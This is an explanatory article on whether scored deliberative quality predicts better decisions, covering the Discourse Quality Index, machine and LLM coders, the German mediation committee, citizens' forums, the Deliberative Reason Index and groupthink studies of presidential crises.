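# Does the measured quality of deliberation predict better decisions, in people and in AI models?

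## How is the quality of deliberation scored, and what counts as a better decision?

Deliberation is the weighing of reasons for and against options before deciding, alone or in a group. Philosophers of democracy value it highly, and since the late 1990s political scientists have tried to measure it. They grade a record of what people said, usually a transcript, against stated standards, such as whether speakers gave reasons, treated opponents with respect and considered the alternatives. Deliberative quality is the extent to which the recorded talk or writing meets such standards. Psychologists have devised similar scores for small groups and for individuals' writing, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now grade the written reasoning of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

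These scores describe a process, but much of the interest in them comes from the hope that people who deliberate well will decide well. Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues (2003) introduced the best-known of the scores in *Measuring Political Deliberation*. They wrote that many theorists believed deliberation leads to better outcomes, that others disputed any automatic connection, and that only evidence could settle the matter. Their paper covered only measurement and did not test the connection.

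Testing whether the quality of deliberation predicts better decisions requires a deliberation score and an outcome criterion, an independent standard for judging one decision better than another. Predictive validity is how well the score forecasts a separately measured criterion. Researchers usually report it as a correlation r, a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two measures rise and fall together. For example, an r of 0.3 between the scores of debates and later ratings of the laws they produced would mean that better-scored debates tended to produce better-rated laws, with many exceptions. If the same person grades both the debate and the law, a high r may reflect little more than that person's general impression.

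### What could make a decision better

The clearest measure of a better decision is whether it matches a correct answer. Mathematics problems have correct answers, as do laboratory puzzles whose clues point to a single guilty suspect, and forecasts can be checked once their date arrives. But few of the questions that reach a parliament have a correct answer, and results from puzzles may not carry over to decisions about tax or immigration.

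For political decisions, researchers often ask experts to rate the consequences, including whether the policy achieved what the government wanted and what losses it caused. Experts can judge cases that no laboratory could stage, such as a cabinet meeting during a war scare. But they also know the outcome, which can influence how they judge the meeting that preceded it.

Another standard is the fairness of the result. Steenbergen and colleagues had this standard in mind for their later research. They distinguished the formal side of a decision, whether a genuine consensus emerged, from the substantive side, whether the decision distributes benefits justly. Anyone who uses the substantive standard must first choose a theory of justice, and a critic with a different theory can reject the verdict.

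Some researchers measure the coherence between people's reasons and their choices, to avoid relying on either a known correct answer or a theory of justice. On this view, two citizens should agree about which option to take about as much as they agree about which considerations matter, and the Deliberative Reason Index measures how far a group meets this condition. A group can be coherent and still be mistaken. For moral questions, the natural criterion is later conduct, because a person can argue well for honesty and still cheat. But conduct is hard to observe, and people behave differently when they know someone is watching.

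Agreement and satisfaction are much easier to measure than the other criteria, so studies often use them as outcomes. They are weaker criteria because neither shows that a decision was good, though both have some bearing on whether citizens accept it. Members of a group may agree because they share an error, defer to the chair, or are tired. Several scoring schemes also award points for seeking compromise, so a correlation between score and consensus partly reflects how the score is defined. People may be satisfied because they got a polite hearing, whatever the group decided.

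### The Discourse Quality Index

The Discourse Quality Index (DQI) takes its standards from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. He argued that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect comes to accept its consequences, including bad side effects, through argument and without coercion. Steenbergen and colleagues derived these requirements from his account: everyone should be free to take part, and speakers should justify their claims, consider the common good, respect one another, aim at consensus and mean what they say.

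Coders score each speech separately. They code only the parts that contain a demand, which is a proposal about what should or should not be done. They do not code clarifying questions.

An invented example shows how the coding works. A town council is debating a motion to close Mill Street to cars during school hours. The shopkeepers want the street to stay open, because vans bring their stock in the morning. A councillor speaks, without interruption:

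> We should close Mill Street to cars during school hours. Drivers cannot see small children between the parked vans, so fewer cars at those hours will mean fewer children hurt, and a safe centre is good for the whole town. The shopkeepers have a fair point about deliveries. They work hard for this street, and I propose that we let their vans in until nine.

| Category | Codes | The councillor |
|---|---|---|
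| Participation | 0: an interruption disturbs the speaker, or a formal decision cuts the speech short; 1: normal participation | 1 |
| Level of justification | 0: no reason; 1: a reason, but no link between it and the demand; 2: one complete link; 3: two or more complete links | 2 |
| Content of justification | 0: mention of group interests; 1: neutral; 2a: common good, as the greatest good of the greatest number; 2b: common good, as help for the least advantaged | 0 and 2a |
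| Respect toward groups that a policy would help | 0: only negative statements; 1: no explicit statement either way; 2: at least one positive statement | 2 |
| Respect toward others' demands | The same three codes | 1 |
| Respect toward counterarguments | 0: speaker ignores them; 1: acknowledges but degrades them; 2: acknowledges them neutrally; 3: acknowledges and values them | 3 |
| Constructive politics | 0: speaker sticks to a position; 1: offers a compromise that belongs to another agenda; 2: offers a compromise that fits the present one | 2 |

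Most of these codes are easy to assign. For content, the councillor gets a 0 for naming children and shopkeepers and a 2a for appealing to the whole town, since a speech can receive more than one content code. The praise for the shopkeepers counts as explicit respect for a group that the exemption would help. The councillor says nothing openly good or bad about the shopkeepers' demand that the street stay open, so the code for that is 1. The councillor explicitly credits their argument about deliveries, so the code for that is 3.

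Level of justification is harder to score. The link from fewer cars to fewer injuries is complete, and one complete link earns a 2. A more generous coder could count the remark about deliveries as a second complete reason, for letting the vans in, and give a 3. The real debate that Steenbergen and colleagues used as their illustration has equally close calls. One member of parliament suggested that parents who needed no receipts could spend a child care allowance on washing machines. The coders gave this a 1 because the speaker hinted at a reason for requiring receipts but never argued for it. They gave a 2 to another member, who said that taxing husbands and wives separately helps women find the courage to leave an abusive household.

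None of the codes depends on whether a reason is true. The councillor's score would be the same if no child had ever come to harm on Mill Street and the vans hid nobody. In their survey of the index's development, Bächtiger, Gerber and Fournier-Tombs (2022) count the substantive quality of arguments among its blind spots. This is a serious gap in an instrument that might predict good decisions, because a group that reasons in complete steps from false premises can score well and choose badly.

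The index also leaves out sincerity, this time deliberately. Habermas requires that speakers not deceive others about their intentions. Steenbergen and colleagues accepted this requirement, but they argued that coding it would mean comparing a speaker's stated preferences with their real ones, which nobody can observe, and that guessing would introduce large errors, perhaps all in one direction. They advised coders to record their impressions of sincerity in notes, outside the score. A legislator who believes an argument therefore gets the same score as one who recites it as cover for a deal.

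It is also unclear how to turn seven categories into one number. Steenbergen and colleagues added up those that rose and fell together. In their debate, level of justification, appeals to the common good and respect toward groups did so closely, with an average correlation of 0.79. Respect toward demands fell as the others rose in the nine speeches that had a code on all five of the categories that varied. Nine speeches are very few, but a later book by the same group, which ends with *Conclusion and research outlook* (Steiner, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2009), reached a similar view with more data. In the book, discourse quality is a cluster of elements, and speakers who justify their claims in a sophisticated way do not always respect the arguments of others. The group often had to analyse the categories one at a time. Bächtiger and Lindell point out that research on deliberation has produced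 no threshold values for high and low quality. A score can therefore rank one debate above another, but it cannot show whether either was good enough.

### Agreement between coders

To check whether scores depended on who did the scoring, two of the index's four authors, Jürg Steiner and Marco Steenbergen, separately coded a British House of Commons debate on women's issues from 27 February 1998. They picked out the same 56 relevant speeches and made nine judgments on each, including three on content of justification. They agreed on 461 of the 504 judgments, or 91.5%.

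The overall agreement rate makes the index look somewhat more reliable than it is, because every speech received the same code on three of the nine judgments made about each speech. No speaker complained of an interruption or offered a compromise, and every speaker mentioned some group's interests. On the other six, the coders agreed on 293 of 336 judgments, about 87%. They agreed least on level of justification, with the same code for 73.2% of speeches, and it accounts for 15 of their 43 disagreements.

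Even 73.2% includes some luck, because two people who assigned codes at random would sometimes coincide. Cohen's kappa removes the luck. It is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of cases on which the coders agreed and p_e the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each code. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For level of justification kappa was 0.615, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 30% of speeches. By a common rule of thumb that is "substantial". The lowest kappa, 0.559, belonged to respect toward counterarguments, although the coders agreed on 89.3% of speeches. Most speeches had no counterargument to respond to, so agreeing was easy, and both coders found the category applicable in only five cases.

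This was a fair start for a new instrument, but it used only one debate and two coders, who had helped to write the rules. It also tested only reliability, which is whether different coders get the same result, and not validity, which is whether the result measures what it should. A kitchen scale that always reads fifty grams heavy is reliable but not valid. Steiner and colleagues conceded that their successful reliability tests did not make the index valid. They argued for its validity indirectly, on the grounds that the scores varied with the conditions and consequences of debate in ways that deliberative theory could explain.

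*Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models* (Liu, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, cites a review of 67 studies and 123 indicators. The review found that many measures like the DQI had low criterion validity, meaning that their scores were often only weakly related to the external standards they should track.

### Machines as coders

Coding by hand is slow, and most DQI studies cover a few thousand speeches at most. *AQuA* (Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) scores comments in online discussions automatically. It adds twenty small modules to BERT, an older language model. Each module grades a comment from 0 to 3 on one feature, such as justification, sarcasm or a proposed solution. The modules were trained on about 13,000 German Facebook comments labelled by trained coders. The AQuA score is a weighted sum of the twenty grades, rescaled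 to run from 0 to 5.

Each feature's weight is its correlation with the judgment of a second set of readers. Nine lay readers judged each of 1,742 comments, and the majority decided whether it enriched the discussion. Proposing a solution has the largest weight, 0.40, followed by justification at 0.29. Sarcasm has a weight of −0.15. Expressions of respect, which make up three of the seven categories of the DQI, have a weight of 0.007, which is almost zero. Some of the weights are unreliable. Behrendt and colleagues were surprised that personal remarks about another user had the third-largest weight, 0.21, but only one of the 178 comments checked for such remarks contained one.

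The system reached an average F1 of 0.78 on comments it had not seen in training. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. It was 0.69 for justification and only 0.37 for relevance to the topic. When Behrendt and colleagues applied AQuA to speeches from Europolis, a European citizens' forum, the three lowest-scoring speeches were all questions, including one from a participant who did not follow what the group was discussing. Such a question may improve the eventual decision more than another polished opinion would, but AQuA gives it a low score and the DQI does not score it. AQuA's weights also reflect what readers find enriching and were not fitted to the quality of any decision.

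Newer work skips the special training and gives the DQI's written rules to a general-purpose large language model (LLM). An LLM that grades text in place of a human coder is called an LLM judge. Bosley (2024), in *Towards Qualitative Measurement at Scale*, tested this on about 1,000 US Congress speeches that experts had already coded. With 25 worked examples in its instructions, the best model differed from the experts by 0.43 points on average. Bosley calls this comparable to human coders, but the comparison rests on a rough conversion in which an average error of one point on a scale from 0 to 4 equals a reliability of 0.75. The conversion doesn't correct for chance agreement, so where nearly all speeches share one code, a model that always gave that code would also count as comparable to human coders.

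Liu ran into the same difficulty and handled it more openly. Two people and a panel of four models coded 200 extracts from House of Commons debates on public safety, using three of the DQI's categories (level of justification, respect for groups and counterarguments). Liu had registered weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, as the main measure of agreement, but the two people scored only 0.12, 0.25 and 0.05 on it. Liu moved to Gwet's AC1, which stays high when one code dominates, because kappa can fall sharply in that case even if the coders rarely differ. By AC1, the two people agreed well on level of justification (0.78) and respect for groups (0.94), and moderately on counterarguments (0.48). The models' agreement with the lead coder was within 0.05 of these scores in each category, and Liu concludes that the models can stand in for a second coder.

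Both statistics are correct. AC1 is high because the coders gave most extracts the same middle code, and kappa is low because they seldom agreed on which extracts were unusually good or bad. One of the two people gave the top code for engaging with counterarguments to 48% of the extracts, and the other gave it to 1%. Kappa is more relevant to prediction, since a score can predict good decisions only through the differences it measures between debates.

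Two studies from autumn 2026 used much stronger models and had the same problem. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, had current models from Anthropic and Google grade 35 debates between simulated Korean citizens, and two of the researchers graded a sample by hand. Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues (2026), in *From DQI to C-DQI*, had six models apply the index to 100 committee transcripts from the Knesset, Israel's parliament. They report Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that works with more than two coders.

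| Study | Material | Coders | Agreement on level of justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steenbergen and colleagues | 56 Commons speeches | Two people | kappa 0.62 |
| Liu | 200 Commons extracts | Two people | weighted kappa 0.12 |
| Liu | The same extracts | Model panel with each person in turn | weighted kappa 0.10 and 0.57 |
| Jang and colleagues | 105 turns of simulated debate | Two people | weighted kappa 0.19 |
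| Jang and colleagues | 630 turns of simulated debate | Two models | weighted kappa 0.27 |
| Shizgal and colleagues | 100 Knesset transcripts | Six models | alpha 0.08 |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because the statistics differ and Shizgal and colleagues graded passages of up to 1,500 words, while the original index grades single speeches. Still, in the recent studies only Liu's panel comes near the 2003 figure, and only with one of the two people. Since human coders disagree as much as the models do, the problem seems to be largely the category itself. Agreement on respect is much higher. In the study by Jang and colleagues, weighted kappa for respect was 0.66 between the models and 0.64 between the people, and in the Knesset study agreement was highest on the categories for respect and decorum. Both human and model coders seem to recognise courtesy more reliably than they judge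 reasoning, though one would expect reasoning to matter more for getting a decision right.

Noise of this kind lowers the correlations that later studies can observe. In the standard formula, the observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. Suppose that a quarter of the variation in a score reflects real differences between debates and the rest is noise. Then even a perfect relation to a perfectly measured criterion would produce an r of only 0.5. A weak correlation may therefore always be due to unreliable measurement. Averaging over many speeches or several coders reduces the noise, so the score of a whole debate can be more reliable than that of any one speech.

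LLM judges also have faults. OpenAI's GPT-6-sol rated the level of justification in the debates it had simulated at 2.75 out of 3, while the two models from other companies gave 1.95, and Jang and colleagues dropped it as a judge. They then had the same simulated citizens speak in isolation, each seeing only its own earlier turns. These monologues scored at least as high as the debates on justification, common good and respect. Scoring speeches one at a time can therefore fail to distinguish a discussion from a set of monologues, which fits the view of Berk, Tomas-Valiente Jorda and colleagues, in *What is a Good Conversation*, that deliberative quality belongs to the exchange as a whole.

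Shizgal and colleagues say that agreement between models is not validity, and they looked for an outside check. Across the 100 transcripts, the DQI scores correlated at 0.59 with the verdicts of another model, which had judged short exchanges as good or bad deliberation. That model had matched human verdicts on 82% of 50 test exchanges, after the team had set aside the exchanges on which the humans disagreed. This check compares two gradings of the talk and does not consider what the committees decided. The same limit applies when researchers use a machine score as the main outcome of an experiment, as *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) does with a DQI that a language model assigns to each chat message. Such an experiment can show that people talk better by the standards of the index, but not whether they make better decisions.

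When the deliberator is an AI model, graders score its reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text the model writes while working towards an answer. Content-based scoring grades the trace on its content alone, without checking it against the model's behaviour or internal computation. The DQI takes the same approach, and the same question of sincerity arises for models, where it is called faithfulness. A trace is faithful if the stated reasons are the ones that produced the decision. Alignment is a model's disposition to act on the intended values, including when it is unobserved or under pressure. As an outcome criterion, it belongs with later conduct because it concerns what the model goes on to do.

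## Do better-scored political debates lead to better decisions?

The most direct test comes from Germany. When the two chambers of its parliament, the Bundestag and the Bundesrat, disagree about a bill, a mediation committee tries to find a version that both can pass. Each chamber sends the same number of members, and they meet behind closed doors. The committee's debates are useful for this question because each ends in a result that researchers can compare with the transcript.

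Spörndli (2003), in *Discourse quality and political decisions*, scored several of these debates with a version of the DQI and related the scores to how united the committee was and how justly its decision distributed benefits. In *Discourse and its consequences*, a chapter of the group's book on parliaments, Steiner, Bächtiger and colleagues (2005) expected better debate to make a genuine consensus or a reasoned compromise more likely and to lead to more egalitarian decisions. They kept to a single committee because institutions affect how well legislators debate, so in a comparison between parliaments they could have mistaken an effect of the institutions for an effect of the debate.

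Only the first expectation held up. Spörndli found that discourse quality had a strong independent effect on unity but practically none on justice, which depended almost entirely on who had the majority. In *The Deliberative Dimensions of Legislatures*, Steiner, Steenbergen and colleagues (2005) likewise concluded from the project that unanimous or nearly unanimous decisions typically followed high-quality debate, but that debate had almost no effect on how egalitarian the decisions were.

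### What a united decision is worth

A unanimous decision is not necessarily a better one. Suppose the two chambers disagree over whether the federal government or the states should pay for new hospitals, and the committee agrees unanimously to borrow the money and let the next generation repay it. The debate may have been courteous and well argued, but the people who will repay the loan were not there to object. Members can also agree because they found wording vague enough for each side to interpret as it likes.

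Unity still has some value here, because the committee's job is to find an agreement and a bill may fail without one. Friberg-Fernros and Schaffer (2017), in *Assessing the epistemic quality of democratic decision-making*, accept that reaching a compromise is sometimes more important than giving reasons for it. Unity is therefore a sign that the committee works, but not that its laws are wise or fair.

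It is also hard to be sure that the talk produced the unity. In *Empirische Deliberationsforschung*, a review of the field, Bächtiger and Wyss (2013) explain that circumstances can shape the debate, which then shapes the result, or they can shape the result directly, in which case the debate explains little. Both routes are plausible in the committee. Steiner and colleagues found that legislators deliberate better on issues that divide them less, where they would also agree more easily anyway. Bächtiger and Wyss report that governing and centrist parties score higher than opposition and populist ones, and suggest that a party that gains votes from a successful law has a reason to be constructive. Spörndli describes the effect on unity as independent, but a correlation across debates cannot fully rule out that members argued politely because they already meant to agree. The DQI also awards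 points for offering compromises, which adds to the problem.

The weak result for justice may be partly because high scores reflect courtesy more than reasoning. Bächtiger and Wyss report that 39% of speeches in the Swiss, American, German and British parliaments contained complex justifications and 12% showed explicit respect. In the most favourable settings, with consensus institutions, weak party discipline, closed doors and moderate disagreement, these shares rose to 54% and 70%. Respect therefore varied far more with the setting than reasoning did. If the same was true between committee debates, a high score would mostly indicate courtesy, which could well help members to agree without making a law fairer to people outside the room.

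Another explanation is that voting power decides the outcome. Where the majority almost completely determines who gets what, very little variation is left for the quality of debate to explain. The finding is therefore strong evidence that good debate did not overcome voting power in this committee, but weaker evidence about what it could do where votes are less fixed in advance.

### Citizens who change their minds

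Citizens' forums have no party whips, but they usually don't decide policy either. Bächtiger and Beste (2017) point out that the institutions in which citizens deliberate well may not significantly affect policy, and that some people think they shouldn't. Researchers have therefore mainly studied whether and how participants' opinions change.

In May 2009, EuroPolis brought a random sample of 348 Europeans to Brussels for three days to discuss migration and climate change in 25 small groups, with simultaneous translation. *Deliberative Abilities and Influence in a Transnational Deliberative Poll (EuroPolis)* (Gerber, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2016) used an updated DQI to code 944 speeches about migration from 13 of the groups. It recorded whether each participant did each of six things at least once: give a sophisticated justification, appeal to the common good, show explicit respect for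 another participant's argument, show explicit respect for migrants, ask a question, and tell a personal story.

To combine the six, they borrowed a model from educational testing. If p is the probability that a participant meets a standard, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = γ(β − α),

where β is the participant's ability, α is the difficulty of the standard, and γ is how sharply the standard separates able participants from less able ones. An average participant had about a 70% chance of telling a personal story, a 50% chance of appealing to the common good and a 37% chance of giving a sophisticated justification. All six standards went together, so people who met the hardest one also tended to meet the others. One participant in ten met all six.

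Gerber and colleagues conclude that the ideal deliberator described in the theory exists, but the standard was fairly low. One success was enough, so someone who spoke twenty times had many more chances to meet it than someone who spoke twice, and the model's estimates of ability may partly reflect talkativeness.

Social class predicted the scores, mainly among participants from central, eastern and southern Europe, but gender and years of education did not. Working-class participants from central and eastern Europe scored about one point below other participants from the same region, while the unexplained spread between individuals was 0.73 points. None of these working-class participants gave a sophisticated justification during the discussion. Gerber and colleagues note that this finding concerns how participants spoke, not how they reasoned inwardly. It still matters for predicting better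 decisions, because a forum could raise its average score by recruiting fewer working-class people, with no reason to think its conclusions would improve.

In groups whose speeches had a higher average level of justification, participants changed their views on immigration more, but not in any consistent direction. The coefficient for the size of the change was 0.130 with a standard error of 0.066, which is just statistically significant by the usual test, and it comes from only thirteen groups. David Sanders had earlier found no link between discussion quality and opinion change at EuroPolis, but he used participants' own ratings of their discussions rather than coded speeches. Gerber and colleagues found no sign that participants had drifted towards their group's average opinion or that the most skilled speakers had imposed their views.

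This is some evidence that reasons change people's opinions, but little evidence that decisions improve, since a participant who gives up a well-founded view for a poor one adds as much to the total change in opinion as one who does the reverse. EuroPolis participants also made no decision, because organisers of deliberative polls leave out a final vote or joint statement to protect participants from social pressure.

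An experiment in Geneva gives another reason not to treat opinion change as success. Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville (2016) had residents discuss political rights for foreigners in different formats. Opinions changed most in groups whose members did not have to take a position at the start. In those groups, discussion was poor, participants learned nothing measurable, and the group's influence on its members was strongest. Groups whose members had to state a position first had better discussions and learned more, but their opinions changed least.

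### Asking the participants

Researchers have also asked participants to rate the deliberation themselves. In the Citizens' Initiative Review, which began in Oregon in 2010, 20 to 24 citizens spend about four or five days studying a measure on which the public will soon vote. They hear advocates and experts, then write a statement for voters with the key facts and the arguments on each side. After fifteen Reviews, researchers asked panellists how rigorous and how respectful the process had been, whether they were satisfied, whether they had learned enough to reach a good decision, and how far their opinion had changed. Panellists who rated the process highly were much more likely to be satisfied and to feel well informed, but their ratings were only weakly linked to opinion change.

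The strong links are difficult to interpret because the same person supplied both ratings. Panellists who enjoyed the week will tend to rate everything higher than those who felt ignored. Suppose this general mood accounts for 40% of the variation in each of the process and outcome ratings, and nothing else connects the two. The ratings will then correlate at 0.4, even if good process has no effect on what people learn. The weak link is with reported opinion change, which is less exposed to mood because a happy panellist has no particular reason to report a changed mind.

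Participants know some things that a coder cannot see, such as whether they felt able to speak. They are less able to judge whether the group missed an important fact, because they may never have heard of it. Feeling that they learned enough also doesn't show that they did. The survey is good evidence that people who find a process fair tend to be content with it, but weak evidence that they judged the ballot measure correctly.

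### The Deliberative Reason Index

*How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) uses the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) to measure how well people's choices fit their considerations about an issue. The index doesn't rely on self-ratings or an outside judgment of the decision. A group can score well without consensus, since two people who see an issue very differently should want different policies. Other researchers have since applied the DRI to AI models.

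The calculation begins with a private survey, which participants answer before and after the forum. Each participant arranges some 20 to 40 statements about the issue from "most agree" to "most disagree", and then ranks a small set of policy options, usually fewer than ten. For every pair of participants there are then two correlations: r_c, between their arrangements of the statements, and r_p, between their rankings of the options. Each pair becomes a point on a graph with r_c on one axis and r_p on the other. On the diagonal, the two correlations are equal. The distance of a pair from the diagonal is

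d = |r_c − r_p| / √2.

Each person's score comes from the distances of all the pairs that include them, and the group's DRI combines its members' scores. Shorter distances give a higher DRI. Random answers give a DRI near 0. Most real groups fall between 0 and 1, but negative values are possible.

The invented dispute over Mill Street can serve as an example again, with five statements and four options to keep the arithmetic short. Ana wants to close the street to cars during school hours. Cleo runs a shop there. Ben shares Ana's worries but has so far sided with the shopkeepers.

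| Rank given by | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Statements (1 = most agree)* | | | |
| Children are in danger at school time | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Exhaust fumes harm the pupils | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| The centre should be pleasant to walk in | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A closure would push cars into side streets | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Shops need their morning deliveries | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| *Options (1 = best)* | | | |
| Close the street in school hours | 1 | 4 | 4 |
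| Close it, but let vans in until nine | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Hire a crossing warden | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Leave the street as it is | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Ana and Ben arrange the statements almost identically, so r_c is 0.9, but their rankings of the options are nearly opposite, so r_p is −0.8. The gap of 1.7 puts the pair 1.20 from the diagonal. Ana and Cleo disagree about nearly everything, with correlations of −0.9 and −1.0, but their pair is only 0.07 from the diagonal. Their disagreement makes sense, since each prefers the options that her own concerns support.

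Now suppose the three talk, and Ben notices that his choice does not fit his worries. He then ranks the closure with an exception for vans first, full closure second, the warden third and the present arrangement last.

| Pair | r_c | r_p before | Distance before | r_p after | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.9 | −0.8 | 1.20 | 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Ana and Cleo | −0.9 | −1.0 | 0.07 | −1.0 | 0.07 |
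| Ben and Cleo | −1.0 | 0.8 | 1.27 | −0.8 | 0.14 |
| Average | | | 0.85 | | 0.09 |

The group is now far more coherent, although Cleo has not moved and still disagrees with the other two.

Something similar happened in a citizens' jury in Far North Queensland, Australia, which considered the future of a rough road through the Daintree rainforest. Its twelve members agreed on many of the considerations at the start, but their preferred options did not reflect that agreement. Niemeyer and colleagues attribute this mismatch to a public campaign in which both environmentalists and developers had made misleading claims. The group's DRI rose from −0.07 to 0.49.

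### Nineteen forums

That jury had the largest gain of the nineteen forums that Niemeyer and colleagues analysed. The index rose in sixteen and fell in three, and eleven of the rises were statistically significant at the 5% level on a one-tailed test. Two control groups answered the surveys without deliberating. Their scores went from 0.40 to 0.28 and from 0.43 to 0.45, so answering the same questions twice does not seem to raise the index.

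The feature that mattered most was group building, meaning what the participants did together before they turned to the issue. Niemeyer and colleagues distinguish five levels. Averaging the changes that they list for each forum gives a steady rise:

| Level of group building | Forums | Average change in DRI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hardly any contact before the information begins | 1 | −0.13 |
| 2. Introductions | 3 | 0.04 |
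| 3. A briefing on the norms of deliberation | 4 | 0.13 |
| 4. Participants work out their own rules | 10 | 0.20 |
| 5. The same, with training such as mindfulness | 1 | 0.24 |

Group building helped most with complex issues, while longer forums did no better than shorter ones. On the most complex issues, forums with more influence over policy tended to have a lower DRI, though the difference was clear only between those with the most and the least influence. Niemeyer and colleagues suspect that participants begin to act strategically when they are close to having power. If so, results from forums with little at stake may overstate how well deliberation works in parliaments and cabinets.

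The pattern across levels is impressive, but two of the five averages come from a single forum each, and organisers who invest in group building may also do other things well. Only 387 of the 722 participants supplied usable surveys, and the others may have reasoned differently. The index can also rise when dissenters leave, even if the remaining participants have learned nothing. In one forum on climate change, the most convinced sceptics left when they realised that their views would not prevail, and deliberative reason improved after they left.

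A larger gap, for the question of prediction, is that Niemeyer and colleagues did not score the discussions themselves. The DRI describes participants' opinions after a discussion. They propose combining it with the DQI to see whether groups that deliberate better also end up with more coherent opinions. Their results show that the design of a forum can improve coherence, but not that a high discussion score would have predicted the improvement.

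### Coherent and wrong

An obvious objection to the DRI is that a group's views can be coherent and its decision still wrong. Ben could instead have resolved his inconsistency by keeping his choice and adopting Cleo's arrangement of the statements. The average distance would still have been 0.09, giving the same index, but two of the three would have opposed closing the street instead of favouring it. The index is also the same whether Ben thought harder about his choice or found reasons to excuse it.

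Niemeyer and colleagues intended the index to be neutral in this way. They argue that a good measure of group reasoning should not require outsiders to judge the substance of the result. Many political questions have no agreed answer, and a researcher who demands correctness on those questions ends up grading citizens by the researcher's own politics. Niemeyer and colleagues also expect that considering everything relevant will help to expose coherent but indefensible views, such as conspiracy theories, which is a reasonable hope but not one the index tests.

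Friberg-Fernros and Schaffer defend a similar strategy for individual arguments. They would check whether a decision follows from the reasons given for it, without asking whether those reasons are true. One advantage is that the argument for a policy can be checked on the day of the vote, whereas a judgment based on consequences depends on when they are assessed. A pension reform, for example, can appear wise after five years and ruinous after thirty. They add that a group that gets the right answer without good reasons has been lucky and can't be relied on to do it again. But they state explicitly that adequate support is not enough to make a decision correct.

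The reply works best for disputes about values, but most political decisions also involve facts. The survey in Queensland covered both, including whether any development belongs in a World Heritage area, on which informed people can differ indefinitely, and whether erosion from the road is permanently damaging the coral reefs below it, which is a question for marine scientists. If the jurors had all been wrong about the reefs and had chosen a road policy on that basis, they could have had an excellent DRI and still defeated their own aims.

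## Do groups that examine their options more carefully choose better?

The DRI does not depend on whether anyone checked the facts, but psychologists who study group decisions look at whether a group considered several options, searched for missing information and thought about what could go wrong. They pay less attention to whether its members appealed to the common good. Examining the options carefully seems to be the feature of deliberation most likely to predict a good decision.

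### Nineteen crises

Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, tested the idea on American presidents and their advisers. They took 19 international crises from the years 1947 to 1973 and counted how many of seven symptoms of defective decision making each president's group had shown. Irving Janis, a psychologist, had described the symptoms with Leon Mann in 1977. In the terms of Janis's later book on the subject, a defective group

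- surveys the alternatives incompletely;
- surveys its own objectives incompletely;
- fails to examine the risks of the choice it prefers;
- fails to reconsider options that it rejected early on;
- searches poorly for information;
- handles the information it has in a biased way;
- makes no plans in case things go wrong.

Outside experts rated how each crisis's outcome affected vital US interests and the level of international conflict. The more symptoms a group showed, the more its decision tended to harm US interests and increase conflict. Spörndli found almost no such link between debate and justice in the German mediation committee.

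According to Janis's theory of groupthink, group members who are too keen to agree examine their options badly and therefore choose badly. Herek and colleagues tested the link between examining options badly and choosing badly. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, a review of the field, counts their study as support for that link.

Nineteen cases can show the direction of a relation much better than its size. If the correlation across nineteen cases is 0.5, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.06 and 0.78. The cases are also not fully independent. Only five presidents held office in those years, so several crises had the same president and many of the same advisers, and one administration's bad habits could appear in the data several times. The first outcome scale rates decisions by US interests, so a decision that served those interests at another country's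 expense would count as good.

### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy and his advisers decided on a naval blockade, and the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles. Janis regarded their decision making as a model. When he first developed his theory, he contrasted two successful decisions, this one and the Marshall Plan, with four disastrous ones.

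Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, reexamined this case, the best documented of the nineteen. In light of new evidence, Herek and colleagues appeared to have used incomplete sources. Welch questioned both their conclusions and their criteria for a good process.

One doubtful case out of nineteen would not usually change a correlation much, but if the sources were inadequate for the crisis that historians know best, they are unlikely to be better for the others. Random errors in counting symptoms would only have weakened the correlation, but counting too few symptoms in the crises that turned out well could create a correlation where there is none.

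*The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* describes how the first accounts portrayed Kennedy as a hero who made the Soviets back down, and how his advisers still claimed victory in the memoirs they published from the 1970s on. Historians have since moved towards seeing the crisis as a dangerous draw in which luck helped. A coder who relied on the early accounts might therefore have found too few symptoms, and an expert who grew up with them might have rated the outcome too generously. Both errors would strengthen the correlation.

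It is also unclear which decision a coder should examine. Esser reports a reanalysis by Clark McCauley, who argued that Kennedy's group made two decisions. The group first agreed quickly that a tough military response was necessary, which McCauley saw as groupthink. It then carefully considered what form the response should take and settled on the blockade. Only the second decision fits Janis's model of a careful process. The same group can therefore get a bad score or a good one depending on which decision the coder examines.

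Coders have disagreed even about whether a case was groupthink at all. One researcher found all eight of Janis's signs of groupthink in the 1980 decision to try to rescue the American hostages in Iran. In 1992, Philip Tetlock and colleagues found that the same decision did not fit the groupthink pattern. Esser trusts the second finding more because the first analysis was more casual.

### When the coder knows the ending

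Hindsight can distort the coding, as flattering memoirs can. Everyone who codes a famous decision knows how it ended, and several of the seven symptoms are hard to judge without that knowledge. For example, a coder who asks whether a group overlooked a major risk has to decide which risks were major, and the ones that came true are the easiest to name.

Suppose every group overlooks three of the ten risks in its plan, and each risk has an independent one-in-ten chance of coming true. In about 27% of cases (1 − 0.9³), at least one of the overlooked risks will come true, and historians will write that the group ignored an obvious danger. In the other 73%, nobody will have much reason to notice what the group missed. A coder who works from these histories will then find that groups recorded as overlooking risks did worse, although all the groups were equally careful.

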